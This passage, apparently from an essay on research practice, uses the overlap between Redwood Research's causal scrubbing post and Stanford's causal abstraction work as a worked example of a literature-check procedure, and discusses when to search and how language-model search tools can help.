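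| Language processing | Swapping hidden representations between sentences to test a theory of what they encode | Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) |

The right-hand column shows which works match each description, not how highly a search engine would rank them.

A search by name gives a poor result. In 2026, a web search for the post's full title with the words "Redwood Research Alignment Forum" produced this list:

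| Place in the results | What appeared there |
|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | The post itself, the early draft, copies, tag pages and summaries |
| 13 | The blog post by Stanford AI Lab on causal abstraction |
| 15 | The abstract of the long theory article by Geiger and others |

The first ten results included nothing from outside Redwood's circle, except perhaps a summary. The theory article probably appears only because later versions of its abstract mention causal scrubbing. In December 2022, searching by name would have helped the authors even less, because hardly anyone else had used the name yet.

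The Stanford researchers' blog post describes testing whether a high-level model is a faithful proxy for a neural one by comparing the causal effects of their components. A search for ways to test a high-level causal explanation of a neural network shares several words with that description, while the name "causal scrubbing" shares only "causal". The passage was enough for the reader who raised the Stanford work under Casper's post to see a connection.

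A researcher could have followed references from the blog post to Beckers and Halpern's theory, and from the paper by Meng and colleagues, which Redwood already discussed, to mediation analysis. Getting from mediation analysis to the Stanford papers would have been harder, because Vig and colleagues do not mention interchange interventions. The procedure therefore includes searching several fields as well as following references.

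Geiger and his co-authors were the closest experts for the fifth step. Jenner and colleagues got feedback from both sides before publishing their comparison, so each side could correct the account of its own method.

Redwood could have stated the differences in two sentences, which would have answered the first question in the comments in advance. Geiger, Lu and colleagues also test a high-level graph by copying activations between inputs, but they change the graph as well and check whether its output matches the network's. Causal scrubbing changes only the network, makes all the permitted replacements in one run, and checks whether average performance is preserved.

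Such a statement can go out of date, as Jenner's list of differences did after the January 2023 preprint. Authors can update a forum post in minutes, but Redwood left its correction to a future paper.

The worked example benefits from hindsight, because it is much easier to describe a method in words that match an older paper if you already know the paper. Someone following the procedure in 2022 without knowing the paper might have written a worse description, or stopped searching after pages of medical studies on mediation. The fifth step partly protects against this, because an expert can recognise a method from a clumsy description. The procedure also cannot prove that no earlier work exists.

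### Projects first, and AI search tools

The advice that Casper criticised is easier to reconcile with a literature check than his complaint suggests. Newcomers often cannot tell which papers are relevant until they have done a project and can say exactly what they did, so a thorough search is easier near the end. But if earlier work answers the whole question, a search at that point comes too late to save the effort. A sensible compromise is to search for an hour or two once the idea is clear enough to describe, and to go through the full procedure before posting.

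Casper told Filan that there is too much machine learning literature for anyone to read it all, and that people who focus on AI safety, himself included, inevitably hear mostly about AI safety papers. He wanted researchers to resist this tendency somewhat, but thought that arguing about exactly how isolated the community was would probably be unproductive. A literature check that takes a few hours is more realistic than a general resolution to read widely, and colleagues can easily see whether someone has done it.

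Search tools built on language models should help with the third step. They can match a description to a text with a similar meaning even when the two share few words, and they can suggest how another field might phrase the question. But they can also invent references or misdescribe real papers, so researchers have to open every paper they intend to cite. These tools would have done little to prevent the omission in Redwood's post if the team never thought to ask. It would have been more useful to have a tool compare the draft with the team's reading list and name the works missing from the draft.

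The full procedure matters most when authors name a method, call something new or say that little work exists on a question, because readers will repeat those claims. Someone who posts rough notes can instead say that they haven't looked for earlier work and would like to hear about it. On a forum, this invites people who know the older literature to comment, and the author can add their references to the post.
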